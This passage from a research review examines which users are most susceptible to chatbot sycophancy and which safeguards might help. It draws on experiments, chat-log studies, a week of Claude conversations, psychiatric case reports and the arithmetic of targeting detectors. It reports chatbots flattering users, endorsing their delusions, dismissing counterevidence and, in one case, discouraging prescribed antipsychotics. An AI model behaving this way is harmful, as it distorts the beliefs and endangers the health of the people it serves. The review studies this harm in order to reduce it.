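Such people may find it harder to think critically about a chatbot's agreement than about an opposing argument, because agreement may not seem to need examining. They might question it anyway, or they might use their reasoning to develop the view the chatbot has just endorsed.

### How the candidates compare

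The traits can't yet be ranked by how strongly they predict vulnerability, because the studies measured different outcomes and most did not vary how much the AI agreed with users. The table includes overestimation of one's own performance for comparison.

| Trait | Best study | What it measured | Direction of the result | Was agreement manipulated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low expertise | Bo and colleagues | Novices' beliefs and debugging | Worse outcomes with the more sycophantic chatbot, but no experts for comparison | Yes |
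| Training | Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Medical decisions with right and wrong AI estimates | Wrong estimates harmed less-trained residents more | No |
| Self-rated expertise | Jones and colleagues | Persuasion by an AI that disagreed | No clear difference | In some rounds, but not tested with this trait |
| Frequent chatbot use | Bo and colleagues | Accuracy of beliefs, weighted by confidence | Frequent users less affected, but the evidence is weak | Yes |
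| Need for closure | Nahar and colleagues | Accuracy ratings of true and false answers | Higher need, smaller gap between true and false | No |
| Need for cognition | Jones and colleagues | Persuasion by an AI that disagreed | Higher need, slightly less persuasion | In some rounds, but not tested with this trait |
| Overestimation | He and colleagues | Switching to the AI's answer after disagreement | Overestimators switched less | No |

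## Chat logs and case reports

Most of the experiments lasted minutes, and no researcher could ethically try to make someone delusional. Chat logs and medical case reports cover people who talked to a chatbot for weeks or months and developed beliefs that led some of them to lose jobs or relationships. These records show in detail what such conversations look like. They are much weaker evidence about who is at risk, because researchers usually learned of these people only after they had been harmed.

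### Logs from 19 users

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, or whose families did. Some logs came through a survey that ran from September 2025 to January 2026, and others through the Human Line Project, a support group. Journalists referred some participants. Of the messages where the model is known, 81% were with GPT-4o and 12% with GPT-5.

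The researchers read samples of the logs and developed 28 categories, such as the user expressing isolation or the chatbot endorsing a delusion. Gemini 3 Flash then scored every message from 0 to 10 for how well it fit each category. In a check of 560 messages, its decisions matched the majority of three human raters 78% of the time.

| Message | Average share across users |
|---|---|
| Chatbot affirms or encourages the user | 65.0% of chatbot messages |
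| Chatbot attributes grand significance to the user or their ideas | 37.5% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot endorses a delusion | 29.4% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot dismisses counterevidence | 2.7% of chatbot messages |
| User endorses a delusion | 15.5% of user messages |

The figure for grand significance is probably too high. In the check of that category, Gemini flagged 13 messages, but a majority of human raters agreed with only 4 of those flags. If the same proportion held throughout the logs, the true figure would be about 12%. Raters agreed with Gemini more often on endorsement of delusions, where a majority accepted 9 of 12 flags.

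Almost nothing is known about these users before they started chatting. Only four gave their age and gender, and the researchers had no official diagnoses and no earlier measure of anyone's confidence. Gemini found at least five messages mentioning a mental disorder in 15 of the 19 logs, and at least five expressing isolation in 16. But the disorders include self-diagnosed ones, and the isolation may have developed during months of heavy chatbot use.

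Confidence may have developed in the same way. Some users began with ordinary tasks such as getting career advice or writing a screenplay. One user discussing physics came to believe, based on the chatbot's mistaken explanation, that they had invented a way to see into the future, and decided to notify space agencies. Someone reading only the end of that log might conclude that the user had always been overconfident. In Chandra and colleagues' model, even a user who starts out undecided can become 99% sure of a falsehood.

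### How strongly users responded

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used almost the same set of messages to estimate how much users and chatbots influenced each other. Their model predicts whether a user's next message will endorse a delusion:

log-odds = α + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂

Here α is the user's baseline, z₁ is the accumulated influence of the chatbot's earlier delusional messages, and z₂ is the accumulated influence of the user's own. Each delusional message adds to z₁ or z₂, and its effect fades turn by turn. A matching equation predicts the chatbot's messages.

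The model fit much worse without β₁, so the chatbot's messages helped predict what users wrote next, even after accounting for the users' earlier messages. This doesn't prove that the chatbot influenced them, because something else, such as worsening mania, could have affected both sides of the conversation. Users had a stronger immediate effect on the chatbot than it had on them, but its effect on them lasted longer. The largest accumulated effect was of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones.

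Differences in β₁ between users are the closest thing to a measure of susceptibility in these logs. β₁ averaged 1.25 with a standard deviation of 0.62, so a user one standard deviation above the average responded about three times as strongly as a user one below it. Relative to their averages, β₁ and users' influence on the chatbot both varied by roughly half. Mehta and colleagues describe the variation in β₁ as small compared with the variation in users' influence, but that influence was also much larger on average. Some users therefore seem considerably more susceptible than others, though the estimate is rough with only 19 people. Without data on their traits, there is no way to tell whether the more susceptible users were overconfident. The labels also record only whether a message endorsed a delusion, so someone who repeated the same claim with growing certainty would appear not to have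 changed.

Newer models might have responded differently. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) replayed excerpts from 18 of the users' logs to other models. The original replies scored 86% for delusional behavior, which includes claiming sentience as well as endorsing delusions, and GPT-5.4's replies scored 16%. Part of this drop arose because the researchers picked excerpts with harmful replies. GPT-4o itself scored only 50% when it answered them again. One version of Grok 4.20 still scored about 70%.

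### A week of Claude conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025, without selecting people because they had been harmed. About 60% of the conversations were with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A smaller model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for three risks: that the user would form distorted beliefs, hand moral judgments to the AI, or hand over decisions and actions that depend on personal values. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a lenient test on a four-level scale.

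| Finding | Share of conversations | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Severe risk of distorted beliefs | 0.076% | 1 in 1,300 |
| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% | 1 in 2,100 |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% | 1 in 5,600 |
| Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis | about 0.3% | 1 in 300 |

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of any kind, compared with under 1% of those about software. When users' beliefs were at risk, it was usually because Claude validated what they already thought, and rarely because it invented something outright. Most of these users sought validation and built on it, and few tested their beliefs against reality.

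These are rates per conversation, not per person. If severe risks of distorted beliefs were spread at random, someone who had 100 conversations would have about a 7% chance of at least one. If they were concentrated among a few people, nearly everyone else would have none. Sharma and colleagues did not follow users from one conversation to the next, so their data can't show which is true, and the answer is crucial for identifying vulnerable users.

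They examined four user characteristics within each conversation: treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it, and vulnerability due to distress or isolation. The more severe any of these was, the more often the conversation carried a risk and the more often that risk appeared to have come true. Treating the AI as an authority and being attached to it were most strongly linked to actual distortion.

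The list of user characteristics did not include overconfidence. The researchers chose characteristics that stood out in early analyses and that could be seen in a single conversation. Some users told the AI that it knew better than they did. If anything, these users seem to have underrated their own judgment. They could still have been overprecise, since a person can defer to a chatbot and then be far too sure of whatever it endorses.

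The links may be inflated because the same model rated both the user's characteristics and the risks from the same text. If a user wrote that they trusted only Claude's ethical guidance, the model could count that both as treating Claude as an authority and as handing over moral judgments. The conversation may also have caused the deference.

Sharma and colleagues also analyzed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe risks received a larger share of thumbs up than average, as did conversations in which users had adopted distorted beliefs. Users who had acted against their own values gave much lower ratings and often expressed regret. This difference makes sense, because someone who has accepted a false belief sees no reason to complain. The ratings come only from people who chose to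 give them, and nobody knows how those people would have rated a more challenging reply. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, where everyone rated the chats, people did not prefer the more sycophantic chatbot.

### Psychiatric history, sleep and isolation

*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 185 reports of harm collected by the Human Line Project, 95 from users and 90 from people who knew them. Clinicians judged that 102 of the reports described delusions. Of all 185 reports, 32% mentioned an earlier psychiatric diagnosis and 6% a psychotic disorder. The Human Line Project also supplied some of the chat logs, so the two studies may share cases.

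The 32% combines two very different groups. Of the people who described their own experience, 55% mentioned a diagnosis, compared with 9% of those who described someone else's. The form for relatives and friends had no question about past diagnoses, so many probably left them out. It did have a question about whether the person had become isolated after using the chatbot, but not about whether they were isolated before. Loss of sleep, which appeared in 16% of reports, was also part of the episode rather than something that preceded it.

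Even an accurate figure for earlier diagnoses could not show whether they raise the risk. For that, researchers would need to know how common diagnoses are among similar users who came to no harm:

odds ratio = [p₁ ÷ (1 − p₁)] ÷ [p₀ ÷ (1 − p₀)]

where p₁ is the share with a diagnosis among people who were harmed and p₀ is the share among those who were not. With p₁ at 55%, the odds ratio is about 2.9 if p₀ is 30%, and 1 (no association) if p₀ is also 55%. The same applies to overconfidence. If every harmed user had been overconfident, this would mean little if most unharmed users were too.

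Case reports by doctors give more reliable histories, but each covers only one person. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history. After taking psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol, he slept about five hours in six nights and talked at length with GPT-4o. He came to believe that his brain had been rewired and perfected. The chatbot told him he had completed "Level 1 of Enlightenment" and discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic doctors had prescribed. Shah and Morrin consider the drugs a more likely cause of the episode than the chatbot.

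The woman in Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues' *You're Not Crazy* (2025) believed that her dead brother had left behind a digital version of himself. She also had no history of psychosis, but UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* mentions several risk factors and several sleepless days. In Palaniyappan and Krishnadas's *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (2026), the illness clearly came first. A socially anxious, withdrawn man of 19 believed that online media were sending him coded messages before he began spending most evenings alone with a chatbot.

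Danish researchers searched the health records of nearly 54,000 people with mental illness, according to Fortune (2026). They found 38 whose chatbot use may have harmed them, including 11 whose delusions had worsened, PsyPost reports. Since everyone in the sample was already ill, the study can't show whether mental illness makes people more susceptible. The 38 cases don't give a rate of harm either, because doctors record chatbot use only if they learn of it. *Characterizing the spiral*, a 2026 review, notes that no published case has established that a chatbot caused a delusion.

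### Grandiosity is not overconfidence

Morrin and colleagues analyzed 102 reports of delusions and found that 57% involved grandiose beliefs, such as having a special mission or extraordinary powers. This is not evidence that overconfident people are the most vulnerable.

Most people are overconfident on some tasks, and their overconfidence usually shrinks when they get good evidence, as it did in Batista and Griffiths' number game. A delusion stays fixed despite contrary evidence, and Mehta and colleagues add that clinically serious delusions involve preoccupation and distress. A grandiose delusion is about the person's own importance or abilities. It can be a symptom of mania, along with racing thoughts and little need for sleep, and it can fade as the episode ends. The grandiose ideas of Shah and Morrin's patient became less prominent over two weeks in hospital as his sleep returned to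 normal. He would probably have had an extreme score on a test of overplacement the day he arrived, but that score would have been a poor guide to how he had rated himself a month earlier.

People can be too sure of a belief without having a high opinion of themselves. Persecutory beliefs appeared in 34% of the reports of delusions. Someone with the delusion that the police are following him is far too sure of that claim, but he may think very little of his own abilities.

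Ordinary overconfidence could still make grandiose delusions more likely. A person who already overrates her ideas might find it easier to believe a chatbot that compares her to Einstein. To test this, researchers would need a measure of each user's overconfidence from before the episode, or at least ratings of overconfidence in the earliest messages of each log. They would also need logs from equally heavy users who did not become delusional.

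### Ordinary users

The Claude study is the most relevant to ordinary users, and its findings match those of the experiments. Risks were highest in conversations about personal relationships, where Cheng and colleagues found that approval had large effects. People tended to like the conversations that distorted their beliefs, much as Rathje and colleagues' participants preferred agreeable chatbots and considered them unbiased. The cases of people with no psychiatric history fit Cheng and colleagues' claim that almost anyone can be susceptible.

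Conlon and Schwardmann found that an ordinary chatbot made people's decisions more moderate on average. That finding is compatible with the delusional logs, because rare extremes can occur even when the average effect is moderating, and researchers collected the logs because they were extreme. The study's participants also chatted for only about three minutes per decision, while the longest conversation in the logs had 5,067 messages. Length may matter, since adding 100 earlier messages to the excerpts in *DelusionEval* raised delusional behavior by about 4 percentage points.

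Nobody knows whether delusional spirals are an extreme form of the small gains in certainty that experiments find, or a different process that usually starts with illness, drugs or lack of sleep. If they are an extreme form, traits that predict those gains might also predict serious harm. If they are a different process, a questionnaire on overconfidence could miss most of the people in danger, including people like Shah and Morrin's patient, whose risk may have changed within a week.

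## Safeguards for everyone or for selected users

A company that wants to protect people from sycophancy can change its chatbot for everyone, or it can identify the users most at risk and change the chatbot only for them. The second approach is worthwhile only if some users are much more susceptible than others and the company can find them. Researchers have tested both kinds of safeguard, but mostly by measuring what the chatbot writes. Far fewer have checked whether people's beliefs change.

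### Changing the model for everyone

The simplest measure is for the developer to add an instruction. In a simulation that Georgia Tech researchers reported in October 2026, a single instruction against simply agreeing with users sharply reduced how much chatbots reinforced delusions. Because the users were simulated, the study measured changes in the chatbots' text but could not measure effects on people's beliefs.

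Such instructions have had mixed results elsewhere. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) had two models judge disputes in which one party was the user. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, still sided overwhelmingly with the user after being instructed not to be sycophantic. GPT-4.1, given the same instruction, overcorrected and became biased against the user. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) tested three models and found that a plain instruction reduced sycophancy less than two remedies that made the models reason. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that an overcorrected model may also ignore good arguments.

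Corrections can also wear off during a long chat. *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them* (Luthra, 2026) reports small tests with simulated users and several models, mainly Claude Haiku 5.5. Telling a model to be honest partway through a conversation made it disagree openly, but within a few turns it drifted back to affirming the user's delusion. It criticized the same claims correctly when it saw them on their own, so it did not lack the knowledge. Luthra suspects, but has not tested, that the model follows the pattern of its own earlier agreement.

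Some changes to the system around the model seem to work better than instructions. When Bensal and colleagues warned a model that its notes about a user might contain misconceptions, sycophancy fell, but accuracy on a separate memory test also fell, from 73.6% to 72.6%. Including the assistant's side of earlier chats in the notes reduced sycophancy more, without lowering accuracy on that test. Dubois and colleagues tested another remedy, turning assertions into questions, which also requires no information about the user.

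Developers can also change the model itself. In Futurism's *Hammer of Witches*, Luke Nicholls, a doctoral student in psychology at the City University of New York, calls the reinforcement of delusions a "preventable alignment failure." *Hammer of Witches* also reports that some leading chatbots reinforce delusions much more than others. When *DelusionEval* replayed chat logs, GPT-5.4 showed far less delusional behavior than GPT-4o.

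Changing the model can also change people's beliefs. Unbiased evidence removed most of the overconfidence in the number game, and in Ryu and colleagues' moral dilemmas, a balanced discussion raised confidence less than praise did.

However, removing praise and validation may not be enough. A three-week experiment by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. Participants with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it 12 times. A second step removed any validating language from the neutral version's replies. People who used the sycophantic version felt more certain of their views than those who used the challenging one, but not significantly more certain than those who used the neutral one. Their certainty stayed flat or declined slightly with repeated use over the three weeks.

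### Warnings, training and second thoughts

Legislators are considering warning labels, which try to make users more skeptical without changing the model. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested these labels on 2,610 people who discussed a real personal conflict with GPT-4o, which was instructed to treat everyone's actions as justified. Of the four banners used above the chat, one was blank, one said that the chatbot was an AI, one added "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong," and one also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being.

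| Effect compared with no label (standard deviations) | AI label | Sycophancy warning | Warning with harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral trust in the chatbot | not significant | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Perceived objectivity | not significant | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | not significant | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Feeling in the right | −0.05 (not significant) | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.09 (not significant) |
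| Willingness to repair the relationship | +0.03 (not significant) | +0.06 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |

The explicit warnings changed what people thought of the chatbot but had no clear effect on what they thought of themselves. This fits Cheng and colleagues' earlier finding that approval had about the same effect whether people believed it came from a human or an AI.

A small benefit is still possible. The researchers had decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 standard deviations would be worth having, and the confidence intervals for feeling in the right include reductions of up to 0.19 and 0.20 for the two explicit warnings. But in Cheng and colleagues' study of real conflicts, people who received approval or disapproval ended up roughly 0.6 standard deviations apart. A reduction of 0.20 would close only about a third of that gap.

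One explanation the researchers suggest is that people accept that a bias affects others but doubt that it affects them. If so, warnings might work worst on people prone to overplacement, although the experiment did not test this.

Training people to use chatbots more critically has changed the chatbots' replies more than people's decisions. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026), 60 people with little chatbot experience ranked items by their usefulness for survival, discussed the ranking with GPT-4o, and then revised it. They did this twice before and twice after watching two videos. The first video warned everyone about sycophancy. The second taught half of them general prompting skills and the other half specific defenses, such as leaving their own assumptions out of prompts and asking for criticism.

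The specific training cut the odds that GPT-4o would repeat a wrong item at the same rank to about a quarter. But GPT-4o still repeated as many of the participants' wrong items overall, and the participants' final rankings were no more accurate. Both groups learned about sycophancy, so the comparison shows only what the extra training added. Sixty people may also be too few to detect a modest improvement.

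Another approach is cognitive forcing, which makes people stop and think, for example by requiring them to commit to an answer before they see the AI's. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review, lists it among the measures that help people rely on AI appropriately, and reports that displaying the AI's uncertainty had no effect. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes three versions of cognitive forcing that failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations among 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among those with a low need for cognition.

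These studies concern people who follow an AI too readily, which is a different problem from sycophancy, where the AI agrees too readily with its user. Having users commit to an answer first could even backfire if the chatbot has access to that answer, because it could then agree with it. *AI Watchdog* notes that researchers have not yet tested cognitive forcing against manipulative design in longer AI conversations.

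Asking people to consider the opposite of what they believe would address sycophancy more directly. *Failing to Falsify* adapted this idea to Wason's number task, but gave the instruction to AI models. Each model had to pick a property of its last set of numbers and make a set with the opposite property. A similar prompt might help human users, but a test on models can't show whether it would.

People may not learn to correct their own mistakes even when an AI successfully corrects them. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), people judged misinformation much more accurately with a corrective chatbot's help, but their accuracy without it declined over four weeks.

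### Adapting to the conversation or the person

Some safeguards intervene only when a conversation looks risky. *The Silicon Mirror* (Shah, 2026) describes a system that looks for persuasion tactics in the user's messages and adjusts the chatbot's behavior to the risk. A second component checks draft replies and sends sycophantic ones back to be rewritten with more resistance to what the user says. On 437 test scenarios, this cut sycophancy from 9.6% to 1.4% in Claude Sonnet 4 and from 46.0% to 14.2% in Gemini 2.5 Flash. *AI Psychosis* (2026) gave chatbots a score after each turn showing how delusional the language had become, and this feedback slowed or reversed the growth of delusional language. Both studies measured the text of conversations, not users' beliefs.

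These systems don't need to know whether a user is generally overconfident, so they could help someone whose risk has risen within days, such as the patient who had taken drugs and barely slept, as well as someone who has always been too sure of himself. AI Nexus Daily's *Chatbots Need Guardrails to Prevent Delusions and Psychosis* (2026) describes a system that cut concerning content by 50% to 79% in trials. But these systems can misjudge conversations too. The article quotes the psychiatric researcher Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who expects that telling early delusions from normal messages "will be extremely difficult", since even clinical experts struggle with it.

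Other researchers want safeguards to account for the user's circumstances. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) had an AI model rate financial and health advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on a seven-point safety scale. Without information about the user, it rated the advice about 5, or safe. When it saw profiles of highly vulnerable users, it rated the same advice about 3, or somewhat unsafe. Adding up to five personal details to the user's question did not fully close the gap.

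In that study, "vulnerable" meant having problems such as debt, isolation or chronic illness. The profiles were invented, no human experts checked the ratings, and nobody acted on the advice. The results support giving a chatbot relevant facts about someone's life, which is different from giving it an estimate of their overconfidence. *PSG-Agent* (2025) goes further, proposing a guardrail that adjusts to personality and testing it on generated user profiles.

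Personal information can also make a chatbot less safe. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) warns that a stored history can lead a model to interpret a harmful request as legitimate. Stored profiles made several models more sycophantic in the experiment by Jain and colleagues. A note that a user is overconfident might lead the chatbot to challenge her more, or to infer that she prefers agreement.

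Some AI companies already let users choose from a menu of personalities, while much of the remaining adjustment depends on users' own instructions, according to LaMontagne's *AI Sycophancy*, an article from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy. Raphaël Raux, an MIT researcher quoted in the article, says companies reveal little about how they adjust sycophancy or whether the adjustments help.

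### Detecting overconfidence

A company could use a questionnaire to identify overconfident users, but people who overrate themselves may also overrate how well they know their own limits. A calibration quiz is better because it compares confidence with correct answers, but it has to be long. If a perfectly calibrated user is 70% confident in each of ten answers, there is a 15% chance that she gets five or fewer right and looks overconfident by at least 20 points. With 50 questions that chance drops below 1%, but few people would take a 50-question quiz before using a chatbot.

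The quiz would also have to cover the subject of the chat, because a geography quiz would be a poor measure of how well a user judges his own lawsuit.

Companies could try to identify overconfident users from their writing instead of giving them a quiz. A single confident phrase is weak evidence, but a longer chat history provides more. The closest tests of this method tried to infer broad personality traits, which may be easier or harder to detect than overconfidence.

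Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, gave three models transcripts of interviews in which Americans talked about recent experiences. They compared the models' guesses with 518 people's answers to a ten-item personality questionnaire. The highest correlation was 0.27, for a tendency to be lazy. The models gave very similar guesses when asked again, so their consistency did not indicate accuracy. When the models were given only about 100 tokens (fewer than 100 words), most correlations were below 0.06. A specialized system described in *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) did better, with an average correlation of 0.37 on more than three million job interviews.

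If a user's messages grow more certain over six months, the chatbot may be the cause. The user might need help either way, but a company that attributed the change to the user's personality could be blaming them for a fault in its product.

### How much harm targeting could reach

Suppose 20% of users are overconfident and agreement affects them 1.5 times as much as it affects others. Counting the effect on each other user as 1, overconfident users carry

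(0.2 × 1.5) ÷ (0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.30 ÷ 1.10 = 27%

of the total effect. Now suppose a detector has 70% sensitivity, meaning it flags 70% of overconfident users, and 80% specificity, meaning it correctly leaves 80% of the others alone. Of every 100 users, it flags 14 who are overconfident and 16 who are not. The flagged users carry

(0.14 × 1.5 + 0.16 × 1) ÷ 1.10 = 34%

of the total effect. That is little better than the 30% a company would reach by picking 30% of users at random.

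The table compares this detector with a perfect one and with a weak one whose scores have a correlation of 0.27 with overconfidence, the best figure in Zhu and colleagues' study. The weak detector flags users with the top 30% of scores, and the calculation assumes that both scores and overconfidence follow a bell curve. The table's figures are all hypothetical because nobody has measured how much more susceptible overconfident users are.

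| Who gets the safeguard | Share of all users | Share of these who are overconfident | Effect reached if 1.5 times as susceptible | Effect reached if 5 times as susceptible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 30% | 20% | 30% | 30% |
| Users flagged by the weak detector | 30% | 29% | 31% | 36% |
| Users flagged by the 70%/80% detector | 30% | 47% | 34% | 48% |
| Users flagged by a perfect detector | 20% | 100% | 27% | 56% |

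If overconfident users are five times as susceptible as other users, they account for 56% of the total effect, and targeting becomes much more useful. The 70%/80% detector would then flag less than a third of users, and those users would account for almost half of the effect. But the detector would need to correlate with overconfidence at about 0.7, far above any correlation in the personality studies.

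A safeguard may not prevent the whole effect on the users it reaches. If overconfident users were 1.5 times as susceptible as other users, a safeguard that worked perfectly for everyone the detector flagged would remove 34% of the total effect. A universal change would match that by reducing the effect on each user by about a third. If overconfident users were five times as susceptible, the universal change would have to reduce the effect on each user by almost half to match the targeted safeguard.

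Overconfident users could also be less susceptible, perhaps because they pay little attention to any adviser. If agreement affected them half as much as others, the users flagged by the 70%/80% detector would account for only 26% of the effect, which is less than if the same number of users were chosen at random.

When the harm is severe but rare, a larger share of alarms are false. In Sharma and colleagues' study, about 1 in 1,300 Claude conversations carried a severe risk of distorted beliefs. A detector with the same 70% sensitivity and 80% specificity would flag a fifth of all conversations, and only about 1 in 380 of those would carry a severe risk. A company might still accept many false alarms if the response is mild, such as an extra check on the chatbot's next reply, but it could not reasonably suspend accounts or alert relatives on the basis of these flags.

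### Costs, privacy and the freedom to choose

Targeting spares most people a safeguard they may dislike. In Naveed and Fain's study, people were less satisfied with the accuracy-first chatbot than with the baseline. Making that change for everyone would affect the 80 users in every 100 who are not overconfident, while the hypothetical detector would apply it to only 16 of them. However, many of those 80 might benefit too. If overconfident users are 1.5 times as susceptible as other users, those other users still account for 73% of the total effect.

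Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues looked for groups especially vulnerable to sycophantic AI, but its effects were not concentrated among people with weaker social ties, more agreeable personalities or more trust in AI. They did not measure overconfidence, and their main outcomes concerned relationships, so their results support safeguards for everyone only indirectly.

Detection also requires companies to study their users. Wang and Kantarcioglu (2025) point out in *Ask ChatGPT* that companies can retain conversations and may use them for training or targeted advertising. An overconfidence score would be valuable to anyone selling risky investments. In Stanford HAI's *AI's Delusional Spirals and What to Do About Them*, researchers suggest filters that flag harmful conversations, but acknowledge that privacy concerns could stand in the way. A filter that checks one conversation and then discards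 the result would intrude less than a permanent psychological profile.

Treating people differently without telling them is paternalistic, because they can't object to a judgment they don't know about. Telling them can stigmatize them, since few people would welcome a message saying that their chatbot disagrees with them more because they are overconfident. They might also dismiss its objections because of the label, even when the objections are good. A universal safeguard singles nobody out, but it still overrides the wishes of people who want agreement.

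A detector for overconfident users would probably make more errors with some groups than with others. If it were trained mostly on American English, it could mislabel people as overconfident because they come from cultures where blunt statements are normal, or because they leave out hedges when writing in a second language. It could also miss overconfident people who hedge out of politeness. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues caution that the effects of agreement could vary in size or even direction across cultures with different norms of social support.

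Their work, published in May 2026, also shows why leaving the choice to users may not protect them. In one experiment, 500 people had a short conversation with each of three unlabeled versions of GPT-4o and chose which one to continue with. Most (54.6%) chose the sycophantic version over the neutral and challenging ones. They were more likely than the other participants to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. Conlon and Schwardmann found no such preference in their decision tasks, so people may want agreement more when they discuss personal problems.

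In the three-week experiment, people who used the sycophantic version reported slightly less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions than those who used the neutral version (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7). They also became nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from the AI as from close friends and family, though they did not spend less time with other people. An adult could reasonably accept these effects in return for feeling understood, as people do when they choose a sympathetic friend over a critical one. The argument for letting users choose is weaker if they don't realize they are giving up accuracy for comfort, or if the chatbot's agreement harms someone else, such as the other person in a quarrel.

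MIT researchers led by Sinan Aral are testing whether different users benefit from different amounts of agreement. According to LaMontagne's article, they distinguish numerical sycophancy, in which the AI moves its answer towards the user's belief, from verbal sycophancy, which includes flattery, reassurance and tone. They ask people at the start how confident they are, and vary the two kinds of sycophancy separately. They suggest that a nervous new employee might benefit from more encouragement, while an experienced manager might prefer plain facts. The article reports no results.

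This distinction suggests a compromise in which users choose the tone while the company keeps the facts and judgments the same for everyone. A user could then have a warm chatbot that still tells her antibiotics don't cure flu. But personalizing the tone alone would not be a safeguard. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, approval made people feel more in the right whether it sounded warm or machine-like, so a chatbot that drops the compliments but keeps agreeing could do just as much harm.
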